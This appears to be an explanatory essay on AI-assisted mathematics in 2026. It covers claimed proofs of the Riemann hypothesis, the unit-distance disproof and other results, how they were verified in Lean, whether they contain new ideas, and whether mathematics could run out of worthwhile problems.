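For larger tables, the determinant has both plus and minus signs, while the permanent has only plus signs. The minus signs allow shortcuts. A determinant of size 50 takes on the order of 100,000 operations, whereas the best known methods for a permanent of that size need more than 10^15. Valiant conjectured that no method will ever compute permanents about as quickly as determinants.

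Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs that VP ≠ VNP as independent and says that both came with Lean code. Three separate checkers had accepted Anthropic's, but no full review by mathematicians was on public record. Having two proofs makes the conjecture more likely to be true, though the increase is limited because most specialists already believed it.

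OpenAI released nine more papers on 24 November. One claims that the fastest possible method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations, which would settle a question open since 1969. Many specialists had expected an exponent of 2, so outsiders need to check exactly what the Lean statement assumes. Another paper claims a faster method than the fast Fourier transform, which computers use to process sound and images. The new method would reduce the work from about *n* log *n* to *n*√(log *n*). For a million data points, that is a four- or fivefold reduction at best, before counting any overhead the method adds.

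The evidence is thinnest for Google's papers. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, a post on therandomarchivist's personal blog, reports that the company's research agent Cogentic produced six on 25 November, on subjects including factoring whole numbers. It also describes Cinna Davis, a sixteen-year-old whose public catalogue of results found with GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 168 entries, 87 of them with their stated results verified in Lean. If the description is accurate, people can now produce new theorems without a laboratory or a degree.

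### The Riemann hypothesis

The most thoroughly checked of the famous claims is also the most important. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and its extension to complex numbers *s*, where the sum itself no longer works. Some of the points where the function is zero are easy to find. His hypothesis says that all the others lie on a single line, where the real part of *s* is ½.

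Those zeros determine how far the primes can stray from a smooth formula that estimates how many there are below *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never off by more than about

$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for *x* above a few thousand. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the formula misses the exact number by 38,263. The hypothesis guarantees a miss of at most 1.1 million. Computers had already confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, but infinitely many remained.

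In a four-page note of 20 November, Alpöge describes how he and an internal version of Claude divided the work. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used functions that are zero many times over at the same point, which can be tested by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge looked for a substitute in a chain of transformations called theta lifts and worked out a simplified case. Claude then proposed that the chain should have √*X* steps for a sum of length *X* over the primes and their powers. In passages quoted by Zvi, Alpöge writes that Claude took tens of comparably surprising steps. He admits in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

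Anthropic did not present the proof itself. Eisenstadt and Metz reported in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that the company declined to comment when the news broke. The only account of who did what therefore comes from Alpöge.

The proof has been checked independently of his account. By the evening of the announcement, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had recorded that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker had accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day. They checked an exported copy, where any malicious code in the original files could do no harm, and used con-leche alongside the other checkers, according to the Lean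 community blog. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on computers at the University of Waterloo and also found no errors.

The communities' certificate covers the classical hypothesis. The code also contains theorems about the generalised hypothesis, which extends the same claim to a family of related functions. Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks on those theorems too, and Rubinstein explains why the formal statements mean what they should. Confidence in the generalised version is therefore high, although the communities did not vouch for its wording.

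Human understanding of the proof is at a much earlier stage. Alpöge has published no version for human readers, and said that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Newspapers repeated that figure, but it is unreliable. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, which reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but fully proves none of them. A shortened version of the Lean proof appeared on 25 November, which fits Alpöge's guess that others would quickly simplify the argument.

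The Clay Mathematics Institute wants mathematicians to understand the proof before it awards anything. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, dated 4 December 2026, accepts that a proof has been "found and formally verified" but calls the way to a "rigorous human understanding" arduous. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hasn't decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

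Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a draft of a rival proof, about 900 pages long, without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He says it still has many problems. If he or others can repair it, AI will have brought the proof forward by perhaps a year or two instead of decades.

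### Failures, cost and selection

A list of successes gives little idea of how good a system is without the number of problems it tried. A model that solves half of 20 problems and a model that solves 5% of 200 both produce ten results. The October release was better than most because OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried. But it published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, according to Leech and colleagues. For the others, outsiders can't see how much the wording of the question helped the model, or how often the model went wrong.

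Stated costs range from about $200 for each of the August results to at least $10 million for Navier–Stokes. The August figure covers only the tokens that led to the ten solutions. It excludes the problems the model failed to solve, the work of preparing the papers, and the cost of training the model. The full cost per theorem is total spending divided by the number of successes. If a company spends $200 on each problem and solves one in eleven, each success costs $2,200.

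Epoch AI avoided some of these difficulties with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved Erdős problems. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on them in September 2026. The model solved 2 (3%) on a fixed budget and reportedly 5 (7%) across all attempts. An outside organisation chose the problems, and the published results include the failures.

A score of 2 out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.4% to 10%, so it doesn't clearly conflict with OpenAI's 9% in October. Earlier systems had also spent months on Erdős's list and solved the easiest problems, so those that remained were harder on average than the original collection. A later model can therefore score lower than an earlier one even if it is much better. Still, the same model family that produced the August results failed on more than nine out of ten of these problems, a failure rate that wasn't reflected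 in that autumn's headlines.

### What the record shows about a trend

The companies' choice of what to publish affects some conclusions more than others, but it can't produce a valid Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Regardless of how many failures the companies left unpublished, the hardest problem that AI has verifiably helped to solve went from a school contest problem to the most famous conjecture in mathematics in sixteen months. Well-informed people didn't expect this. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis, according to Understanding AI.

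The number of results is much weaker evidence. OpenAI released 722 papers on one day in October and nine on one day in November, but the drop mostly reflects when the company chose to publish and how many problems it had tried.

It is more informative to follow the same problem from one release to the next. Three questions appear more than once in OpenAI's releases, as the company's August page, the list by Fortnow and the report by Root.cz show:

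| Question | August | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard is an *n* × *n* permanent? | a formula needs at least about *n*⁴/log *n* operations | writing it as a determinant needs a table of size at least about *n*³ | no fixed power of *n* is enough |
| Exponent for multiplying matrices | | at most 2.25 | exactly 2.25 |
| Steps in a Fourier transform | | fewer than *n* log *n* | about *n*√(log *n*), and no fewer |

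If these claims hold up, OpenAI's systems went from partial answers to complete ones within about three months. Possible explanations include a better model, more computing, or the use of October's results in November's work. The last would matter most for lasting growth, because it would mean that AI's results make further results easier. Root.cz reports that many of the new results share one framework, based on the geometry of tensors, which is some evidence that the later results built on earlier ones.

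Anthropic took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in September and reported doing it in 30 hours in November, nearly nine times as fast. But the second attempt may have benefited from the code of the first, and it may have used more machines at once. Elapsed time alone doesn't show that the work required less computing.

The record covers too few months to show whether gains are leveling off. Testing successive models on the same unsolved problems with the same budget would give better evidence. The problems still unsolved among Epoch's 68 Erdős problems could be used for this, but not the others, because later models may have read their published solutions.

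## Whether the new proofs contain new ideas

How long AI's gains last depends partly on whether the systems' proofs introduce new concepts. Mathematicians can use a new concept on other questions, so it could keep discovery going after the easier problems in the backlog have been solved. A proof that combines two known methods may settle its question and do little else.

### What counts as building a theory

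The standard human example of a new idea is Évariste Galois's work on equations, from around 1830. Mathematicians already had formulas that solve every equation of degree two, three or four using arithmetic and roots. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel showed that no such formula works for every equation of degree five. Some of these equations can still be solved that way, but nobody had a general way to tell which.

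Galois studied ways to rearrange an equation's solutions. For example, *x*⁴ − 5*x*² + 6 = 0 has the solutions √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. There are 24 ways to rearrange them, but most turn some true statements about the solutions into false ones. Swapping √2 and √3 makes the statement "the square of the first solution is 2" false. Only four rearrangements keep every statement of this kind true, and mathematicians now call them the equation's Galois group. Galois proved that an equation can be solved with arithmetic and roots if and only if its group breaks down, step by step, into pieces in which the order of any two rearrangements doesn't matter.

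Galois's original question was about formulas for solving equations and did not mention groups. Groups later became useful outside the study of equations, and physicists now use them to classify particles. This suggests a two-part test for theory building. A result has to define a new concept that its question didn't contain, and other people have to be able to use that concept on their own questions. The second part takes time. Galois died in 1832, and his main paper appeared only in 1846, so a result from 2026 may fail the test because it is recent.

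### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. With nine points, a straight row gives eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid gives twelve, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Erdős did better with a much finer grid, in which each point is one unit from many points that are not its immediate neighbours.

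To find a good spacing, treat the grid point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In this number system, 5 factorises as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and 13 as (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives, for example,

$$(2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i, \qquad (2+i)(3-2i) = 8-i$$

Both points are at distance √65 from the origin, because 16 + 49 and 64 + 1 both equal 65. Counting all the choices of factors and quarter turns, 16 grid points lie at that distance. Each further prime of the right kind (17, 29, 37 and so on) doubles that number. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes the distance 1.

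Each extra prime also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be larger, and the small primes soon run out. Erdős obtained about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* can be any constant below ln 2 (about 0.69). The extra exponent *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the extra exponent above a fixed positive number. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved the best upper limit, which is of order *n*^(4/3), in 1984.

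On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture using number fields, which are number systems made by adding the solutions of a polynomial equation to the ordinary fractions. A field's degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. Erdős's system has degree 2, while numbers of the form *a* + *b*√3 + *ci* + *di*√3 make up a field of degree 4. In a field of degree *D*, a prime can split into as many as *D* factors, or *D*/2 pairs, so a single prime gives up to 2^(*D*/2) choices, compared with two in Erdős's system.

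Terence Tao gives a rough calculation on his blog, in What's new's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026). With *t* primes of size about *T*,

$$n \approx T^{Dt/2}, \qquad \text{partners per point} \approx 2^{Dt/2} = n^{\ln 2/\ln T}$$

Erdős kept *D* at 2 and used more and more primes, so the primes had to get larger and the exponent shrank. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and let *D* grow, so *T* and the exponent stayed constant. The points form a lattice in a space of many dimensions, and the last step of the proof projects part of it onto the plane.

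The rough calculation ignores the fact that factorisation is not unique in many number fields. Once √−5 is available, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). This wastes some of the choices, and the waste can grow quickly with the degree. The proof needs an infinite sequence of fields in which the waste stays smaller than the gain and the chosen primes still split. Their existence follows from a theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964, which shows that a certain Galois group is infinite.

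OpenAI's proof gives *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero but doesn't specify its value. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026), Will Sawin of Princeton reworked every step of the proof and obtained a δ of 0.014. Someone also used Anthropic's Mythos model to find an easier construction that needs less number theory but gives a weaker result.

| Construction or limit | Extra exponent |
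|---|---|
| Erdős, 1946 | *c*/log log *n* |
| Found with Mythos, 2026 | *c*/log log log *n* |
| OpenAI's proof as simplified by mathematicians, May 2026 | 6 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Sawin, May 2026 | 0.014 |
| Best known in July 2026 | 0.036 |
| Upper limit, 1984 | 0.333 |

These figures describe growth as *n* becomes very large. Taken at face value, the formulas give Erdős's grid more pairs than Sawin's construction until *n* has about 10²¹ digits.

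### Where the ideas came from

Nine mathematicians, including Gowers, Tsimerman and Thomas Bloom, wrote a simplified proof with their own comments. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) trace most of the proof's parts to earlier work. The step that deals with non-unique factorisation resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh used for a different purpose. The proof also uses a kind of infinite sequence of fields that Hendrik Lenstra had used to construct error-correcting codes. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to make infinitely many primes split in such a sequence, which is more than the proof needs.

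The AI-written paper didn't properly credit these ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, one of the nine, told Scientific American that the same omission by a human who knew the earlier results would be professional malpractice. Like Schneier and Rafi, she believes experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one.

A Lean version shows more exactly what the proof takes from earlier work. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes 14,831 lines of code that check the entire argument except for two older theorems, one by Golod and Shafarevich and one by Shafarevich.

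The main new step was to let the field's degree grow, and Sawin explains why experts had little reason to try it. In any field of fixed degree, the natural method gives exactly Erdős's bound. Someone who replaced the grid with a more complicated field would see no improvement, and so would have no reason to expect one from an even more complicated field. Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

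The nine quote the AI's reasoning, which describes enormous degree as a possible source of counterexamples. Shankar, another of the nine, noticed that the AI tried many ideas quickly and then worked out the crucial one methodically. But the public document, OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, is a rewritten summary, so it is weak evidence of how the model first came to the idea.

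Arul Shankar credits current models with original and ingenious ideas. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Bloom thinks the proof shows that number theory has much more to contribute to such geometry problems than people suspected, but he points out that it adds no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

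Gowers suggests measuring this kind of difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. For the unit-distance problem, the first hint is to look for a counterexample. The next is, in effect, to generalise Erdős's grid, and another is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Sawin, who suggested the last hint, thought an expert would probably still need more help. Gowers still guesses that the full list is fairly short. He thinks it would be quite a bit longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related Erdős problem, which asks how many different distances *n* points must have, because that proof relied on several surprising ideas.

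A later experiment fits his guess. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gave the problem to a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. After 15 rounds, the system had written a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. This suggests that more than one company's model could reach the idea, but it doesn't show that Google's model would have found it unprompted, because the researchers already knew that a counterexample existed and were judging their own system.

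### What mathematicians took from the proof

Other researchers soon applied growing degree to their own questions. The first major result concerned sums and products. The numbers from 1 to 10 have 19 different pairwise sums and 42 different products. The ten powers of 2 from 1 to 512 have 19 different products and 55 different sums, the most that ten numbers can have. The sum-product conjecture says that for a large set, at least one of the two counts must be close to the square of the set's size.

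In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved the conjecture for real numbers, although it may still be true for whole numbers. They say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try fields of large degree. GPT-5.5 Pro suggested one short lemma, but the main ideas were almost entirely human. In October, *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (Lemley and Chew, 2026) proved that this kind of construction can't work inside any fixed number field, so the degree of the fields must grow.

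The technique also spread to other subjects. *Congruent copies of finite patterns in planar point sets* (2026) uses Sawin's fields to count copies of a whole pattern instead of a single distance. In November, *Power loss for the local Mizohata--Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* (2026) applied the ideas of the unit-distance and sum-product proofs to a problem in harmonic analysis, the study of waves. The mathematician Cosmin Pohoata proposed the name "vertical amplification" for the technique. It has made a good start on the second part of the test but does less well on the first, because the number fields and the infinite sequences of them are decades old.

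*The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (Pohoata, July 2026) also uses fields of high degree to solve a problem about points and lines. The problem is how far each of *n* points in a square, each with its own line through it, can be kept from all the other points' lines. The best earlier construction achieved a distance of about *n*^(−0.811), while the upper limit was about *n*^(−2/3). That construction relied on large sets of whole numbers in which no two members differ by a perfect square, and the largest such sets that anyone can construct below *N* have only about *N*^0.733 members.

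The new idea replaces these whole numbers with members of a number field whose trace is zero. In the field made by adding √2 to the fractions, the trace of *x* + *y*√2 is its sum with *x* − *y*√2, which is 2*x*. The trace of a square is

$$\text{trace}\bigl((x + y\sqrt{2})^2\bigr) = 2\,(x^2 + 2y^2)$$

This is positive unless *x* and *y* are both zero. The difference of two numbers with trace zero also has trace zero, so it can never be a nonzero square. Requiring trace zero removes only one of the field's dimensions, which hardly matters in a field of high degree. The distance then comes arbitrarily close to *n*^(−2/3), which settles the problem. The same construction also disproved a conjecture by Pohoata and three colleagues about finite number systems.

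Pohoata notes that high degree plays a very different role here than in the unit-distance proof. The idea is new to the problem, but the trace is a standard tool, and a student of number theory can follow the key step in a few lines. In Gowers's terms, the hint is short, though specialists on the problem had missed it.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, from July 2026, has a different character. The conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as *F*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*², *y*). It is easy to undo this map, because (*u*, *v*) goes back to (*u* − *v*², *v*). The map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches area near each point, is

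$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2y \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1$$

In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. A nonzero determinant means that the map doesn't fold or flatten space near any point, so two points that are close enough together can't land on the same spot. The conjecture implies that two points far apart can't either.

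This fails if the formulas need not be polynomials. The map

$$(x, y) \mapsto \left(\sqrt{2}\,e^{x/2}\cos(y e^{-x}),\ \sqrt{2}\,e^{x/2}\sin(y e^{-x})\right)$$

has determinant 1 everywhere but sends both (0, 0) and (0, 2π) to (√2, 0). It wraps the plane round the origin again and again, using the fact that sines and cosines repeat. Polynomials don't repeat, so a polynomial counterexample has to bring distant points together in some other way.

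A blind search is hopeless because there are too many possible maps. Three polynomials of degree 6 in three variables have 252 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹²⁰ maps. For the determinant to be constant, the coefficients of all 815 of its non-constant terms must be zero, and almost no choice achieves that. In 1983, Tzuong-Tsieng Moh ruled out every counterexample in two variables of degree 100 or less.

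Checking a proposed counterexample is routine by comparison. A computer algebra program multiplies out the determinant to see whether everything except a constant cancels. It then evaluates the map at two different points and compares the results. Such a claim can fit in a social-media post, as this one did. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites a 22 July article in The Conversation whose headline quotes the post: "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx".

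A list of coefficients shows that the conjecture is false but doesn't explain why the map is a counterexample or how to find another. Other mathematicians can study the map, but it doesn't give them a method they can use, as the unit-distance proof did. The result would pass the test for theory building only if someone showed that the map belongs to a general construction with further uses.

### Finishing Balaban's programme

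The Yang–Mills proof, which OpenAI announced on 26 October, builds on a large body of human theory. Yang–Mills equations describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Physicists use approximations to calculate with them, and the predictions match experiments extremely well. The Millennium Prize problem requires a proof that the exact theory exists without contradictions and has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

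The new proof addresses only the first of these. According to Mint, it builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Balaban replaced continuous space and time with a grid of points, on which every quantity is finite. The hard part was showing that nothing becomes infinite as the grid gets finer. He averaged the fields over small blocks of the grid, then over larger blocks, and bounded the error at each stage.

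Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, who helped write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme apart from its great complexity. He thinks ten Balabans would have finished it in the 1990s. On that view, the AI supplied labour that the programme had lacked for thirty years, which isn't evidence that AI could have started the programme. That labour could still matter a great deal for the pace of discovery, since mathematics has other programmes with too few people to finish them.

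OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, states the right problem, and they published the code. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page version written in ordinary language, which the physicists say they "do not claim to fully understand". Their verdict is therefore evidence that the theorem is true, but it is little help in judging how much of the argument goes beyond Balaban's work.

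Witten calls the result a very important milestone, although he doubts that it will change how physicists work. A proof of the mass gap might change that work, because it could help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. He knows of no earlier research programme that an AI could complete to reach such a proof, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". An AI that found one would probably have to supply much of the missing theory itself.

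### A proof that its closest expert could not explain

One of OpenAI's ten August results concerns quantum parallel repetition, which is about games for two players who can't communicate. A referee asks each player a question and decides from their answers whether the pair wins. Suppose even their best strategy sometimes fails, and the referee plays *n* copies of the game with them at once. The problem is to determine how fast their chance of winning every copy falls as *n* grows.

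Players see all their questions before they answer, so they can arrange for their failures to occur in the same copies of the game. Their chance of winning all *n* copies can therefore be higher than if the copies were independent, when a 90% chance in one game would become 0.9^*n*. Uriel Feige found a game in which players' best chance of winning is one half, whether they play one copy or two at once. In the 1990s Ran Raz proved that the chance of winning every copy still eventually falls exponentially as copies are added. His theorem didn't cover players who share entangled quantum particles, which can make their answers agree in ways that ordinary players' answers can't.

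Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance also falls to zero for entangled players, but he could show only that it falls like a power of *n*, which is much slower than an exponential decline. At 100 copies, for example, 1/√*n* is still 10%, while 0.9^*n* is below 0.003%. OpenAI's model proved that the decline is exponential.

Yuen (2026) gave his first reaction in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the day after the announcement. He writes that the proof starts where his own paper stopped and overcomes the limits of his method with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know, at least collectively. He had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier, and it made little progress.

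Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because it came with Lean code, but he didn't yet understand it. He thought that checking all the calculations might take an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach, whether it belongs to a wider theory that makes it obvious, or what else it could prove. OpenAI's account of the reasoning was little help, since it goes straight from the problem to the crucial transformation, and the rest is calculation. The paper's explanations of routine material are long, while its most interesting step first appears deep in Section 4, without any emphasis.

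Yuen's question is close to the second part of the test, whether the proof contains something people can use elsewhere. Human authors usually say which step is new, because they want credit for it and want others to use it. Readers of this proof had to look for that step themselves. If AI papers continue to be written this way, mathematicians could overlook a useful idea in a proof they have already accepted.

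### Recombination as a source of new material

Anyone who calls the unit-distance proof mere recombination would have to say the same of much celebrated human work. Galois, for example, built on existing ideas. Joseph-Louis Lagrange had studied rearrangements of an equation's solutions in 1770, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy had studied rearrangements in their own right. Mathematicians also admire short proofs made from existing tools. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto compares the unit-distance result with Zeev Dvir's proof of the Kakeya conjecture for finite number systems and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture in computer science. Both Gowers and Tsimerman would have recommended the unit-distance paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

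This is a good answer to the charge that AI's results are worth less than human ones. It doesn't settle whether the gains will last, because new theories supply ideas for later work to combine. The unit-distance proof, for example, depends on showing that a Galois group is infinite, which uses a concept Galois introduced nearly two centuries earlier. If nobody added such concepts, later systems would have less and less left to combine.

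Combining known ideas also adds some new material. Growing degree was an unusual choice in May, but by November it was a named technique used in several areas. So far, people have mostly used it to construct examples and counterexamples, whereas Galois's groups changed what mathematicians study.

This difference probably matters more in some subjects than in others. Litt works in algebraic and arithmetic geometry, where he thinks well-known problems usually need new theory and are seldom solved by a clever argument. In May he wrote that AI had hardly affected his field, though he expected that to change soon. He told Scientific American that AI had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed something, but that such cases may not be rare.

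### Proofs that people have yet to understand

None of the four results is yet a clear case of theory building by this test. The unit-distance proof comes closest, because it gave other people a technique. There is less evidence from the other three because one is a map with no explanation, the written Yang–Mills proof is secret, and Yuen had only begun to study the quantum proof when he wrote about it.

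The Riemann proof may be a better candidate for a new idea. It uses a chain of theta lifts in place of derivatives, and if that substitute also worked on other questions about whole numbers, it would be a major new concept. But using such a chain was Alpöge's idea. Until specialists can explain the steps that Claude added, nobody can tell whether those steps contain a new concept or only a very long calculation. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the paper and the code don't match, so it is unclear even which argument specialists should assess.

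The proofs people have already understood are also a biased sample. Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, points out that the simplified unit-distance argument fits into a few pages, and that a longer one might have put off the people who checked it. A short proof is more likely to be a clever combination, because a new theory usually takes many pages to set up. So early reviewers will tend to find recombination even if some of the longer proofs contain new theory. But length isn't evidence of new theory, as the 1,147 pages along Balaban's route show.

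Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon become very good at building theories and formulating definitions. If it does, a later model could build on the definitions in an earlier model's Lean proof before anyone has explained them, and mathematicians would then see new theorems before they understood the theory behind them.

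## Whether mathematics will run out of problems worth solving

In late 2025 Terence Tao expected AI systems to sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years, including some high-profile ones, according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. Progress over the following year roughly matched his expectation. But such a sweep ends when it has covered the conjectures already in the literature, and many people who expect the gains to level off think of open problems as a finite backlog that AI is quickly using up. Whether the backlog can run out depends on whether mathematics has an end and where new problems come from.

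### What Gödel's theorem guarantees

In a trivial sense mathematics never ends, because sums such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3 go on for ever. Kurt Gödel proved something much stronger in 1931. Take any set of axioms that a computer could list, that covers ordinary arithmetic and that is consistent, meaning that it never leads to both a statement and its opposite. His first incompleteness theorem is that those axioms can neither prove nor disprove some statement about whole numbers. (J. Barkley Rosser gave the theorem this form in 1936. Gödel had assumed slightly more than consistency.)

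Gödel assigned a number to every statement and every proof, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. For a system *F*, he could then construct a statement *G* such that

$$G \text{ is true} \iff F \text{ contains no proof of } G$$

Suppose *F* proves only true statements. If *F* proved *G*, then *G* would be true, and *F* would contain no proof of it, which is a contradiction. So *F* doesn't prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true. Mathematicians can add *G* as a new axiom, but the larger system then has an unprovable statement of its own, and so on without end.

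The theorem guarantees infinitely many truths, but not infinitely many interesting ones. Every statement in this chain is constructed the same way, so anyone who understands the first will learn little from the thousandth.

Some unprovable statements are interesting in their own right. One concerns sequences like the following, which starts at 4. Writing 4 as 2², replacing each 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 26. Writing 26 using powers of 3, replacing each 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next term is 60, and the sequence takes a number of steps with more than 121 million digits to reach zero. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that such a sequence reaches zero from any starting number. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that this can't be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic, so Goodstein had needed stronger ones. Nobody knows how common interesting unprovable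 statements are.

The number of statements that a person could read is finite but enormous. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. If mathematics runs short of anything, it will be problems that somebody wants solved. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, points out that many difficult problems are uninteresting. It argues that the Millennium problems excite people because a respected community cares about them and understands why they matter.

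### Lagrange, Horgan and Rescher

In the eighty years after Joseph-Louis Lagrange worried that mathematics might run out, mathematicians discovered new geometries, Galois invented his groups and Riemann connected the primes to his zeta function. Lagrange had written to Jean d'Alembert in 1781 that the mine of mathematics was already very deep, and that mathematicians would have to abandon it sooner or later unless somebody found new veins.

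The science journalist John Horgan generalized Lagrange's point about Newton in *The End of Science* (1996). He held that relativity, quantum mechanics, natural selection and the Big Bang theory are broadly right, so later scientists will mostly fill in details. Theories that go further, such as string theory, may be impossible to test. In 1998, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Few had expected this, but it hasn't yet led to a theory on the scale of those Horgan listed.

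Horgan's argument assumes that there is one world to describe. It applies less well to mathematics, where Bolyai and Lobachevsky added a second geometry and left Euclid's intact. He predicts a form of saturation in which results keep coming, perhaps in greater numbers, but the most important ones are in the past.

Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, took nearly the opposite view in books such as *The Limits of Science* (1984). He started from Immanuel Kant's 1783 remark that every answer drawn from experience gives rise to a new question. Rescher's explanation was that questions depend on assumptions, which new answers can supply. For example, nobody could ask where the zeros of Riemann's function lie until Riemann had extended it to complex numbers. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture also fits, because it replaced a yes-or-no question with the question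 of which exponent between 0.036 and 0.333 is correct.

If Rescher is right, questions will never run out. But his principle doesn't guarantee that new questions will be as important as old ones, so his view is compatible with Horgan's.

### Tao on the supply of problems

Rescher thinks new questions come from answers, while Tao puts more weight on what happens before anyone has an answer. In his Caltech lecture of 9 October, Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide people exploring mathematics but aren't the destination. He argues that failed attempts and partial progress can yield more valuable insights than the final solution, The Indian Express reports. According to The Decoder, he also thinks that slow human proofs have useful side effects, such as new research directions and a record of instructive dead ends. A system that goes straight to the answer produces few of these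 side effects.

In a September post that Willison (2026) reproduces in part, Tao wrote that fruitful open problems are being "mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce. By October he was calling further blind optimisation of problem-solving "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics".

A simple formula shows where Tao and Rescher differ. Suppose that a problem stays open for *T* years, that people's struggles with it suggest ρ worthwhile new problems a year, and that its solution suggests σ more. Then

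$$\text{new problems per solved problem} = \rho\,T + \sigma$$

With ρ = 0.05, *T* = 30 and σ = 0.5, each solved problem leaves two new ones. If AI cuts *T* to one year and changes nothing else, each leaves only 0.55, and a stock of 100 problems leads to about 122 more before none are left. But if σ is above 1, as Rescher's view suggests, problems won't run out however quickly they are solved. Nobody has measured ρ or σ, though the papers that took up growing degree within months of the unit-distance proof show that σ can be large for a single result.

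Tao's example of the harm is about gaps between prime numbers. According to Mint, a young mathematician, Stadlmann, published a proof on a long-standing problem about the size of these gaps, and within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Tao was relieved that she had published before the problem was "contaminated".

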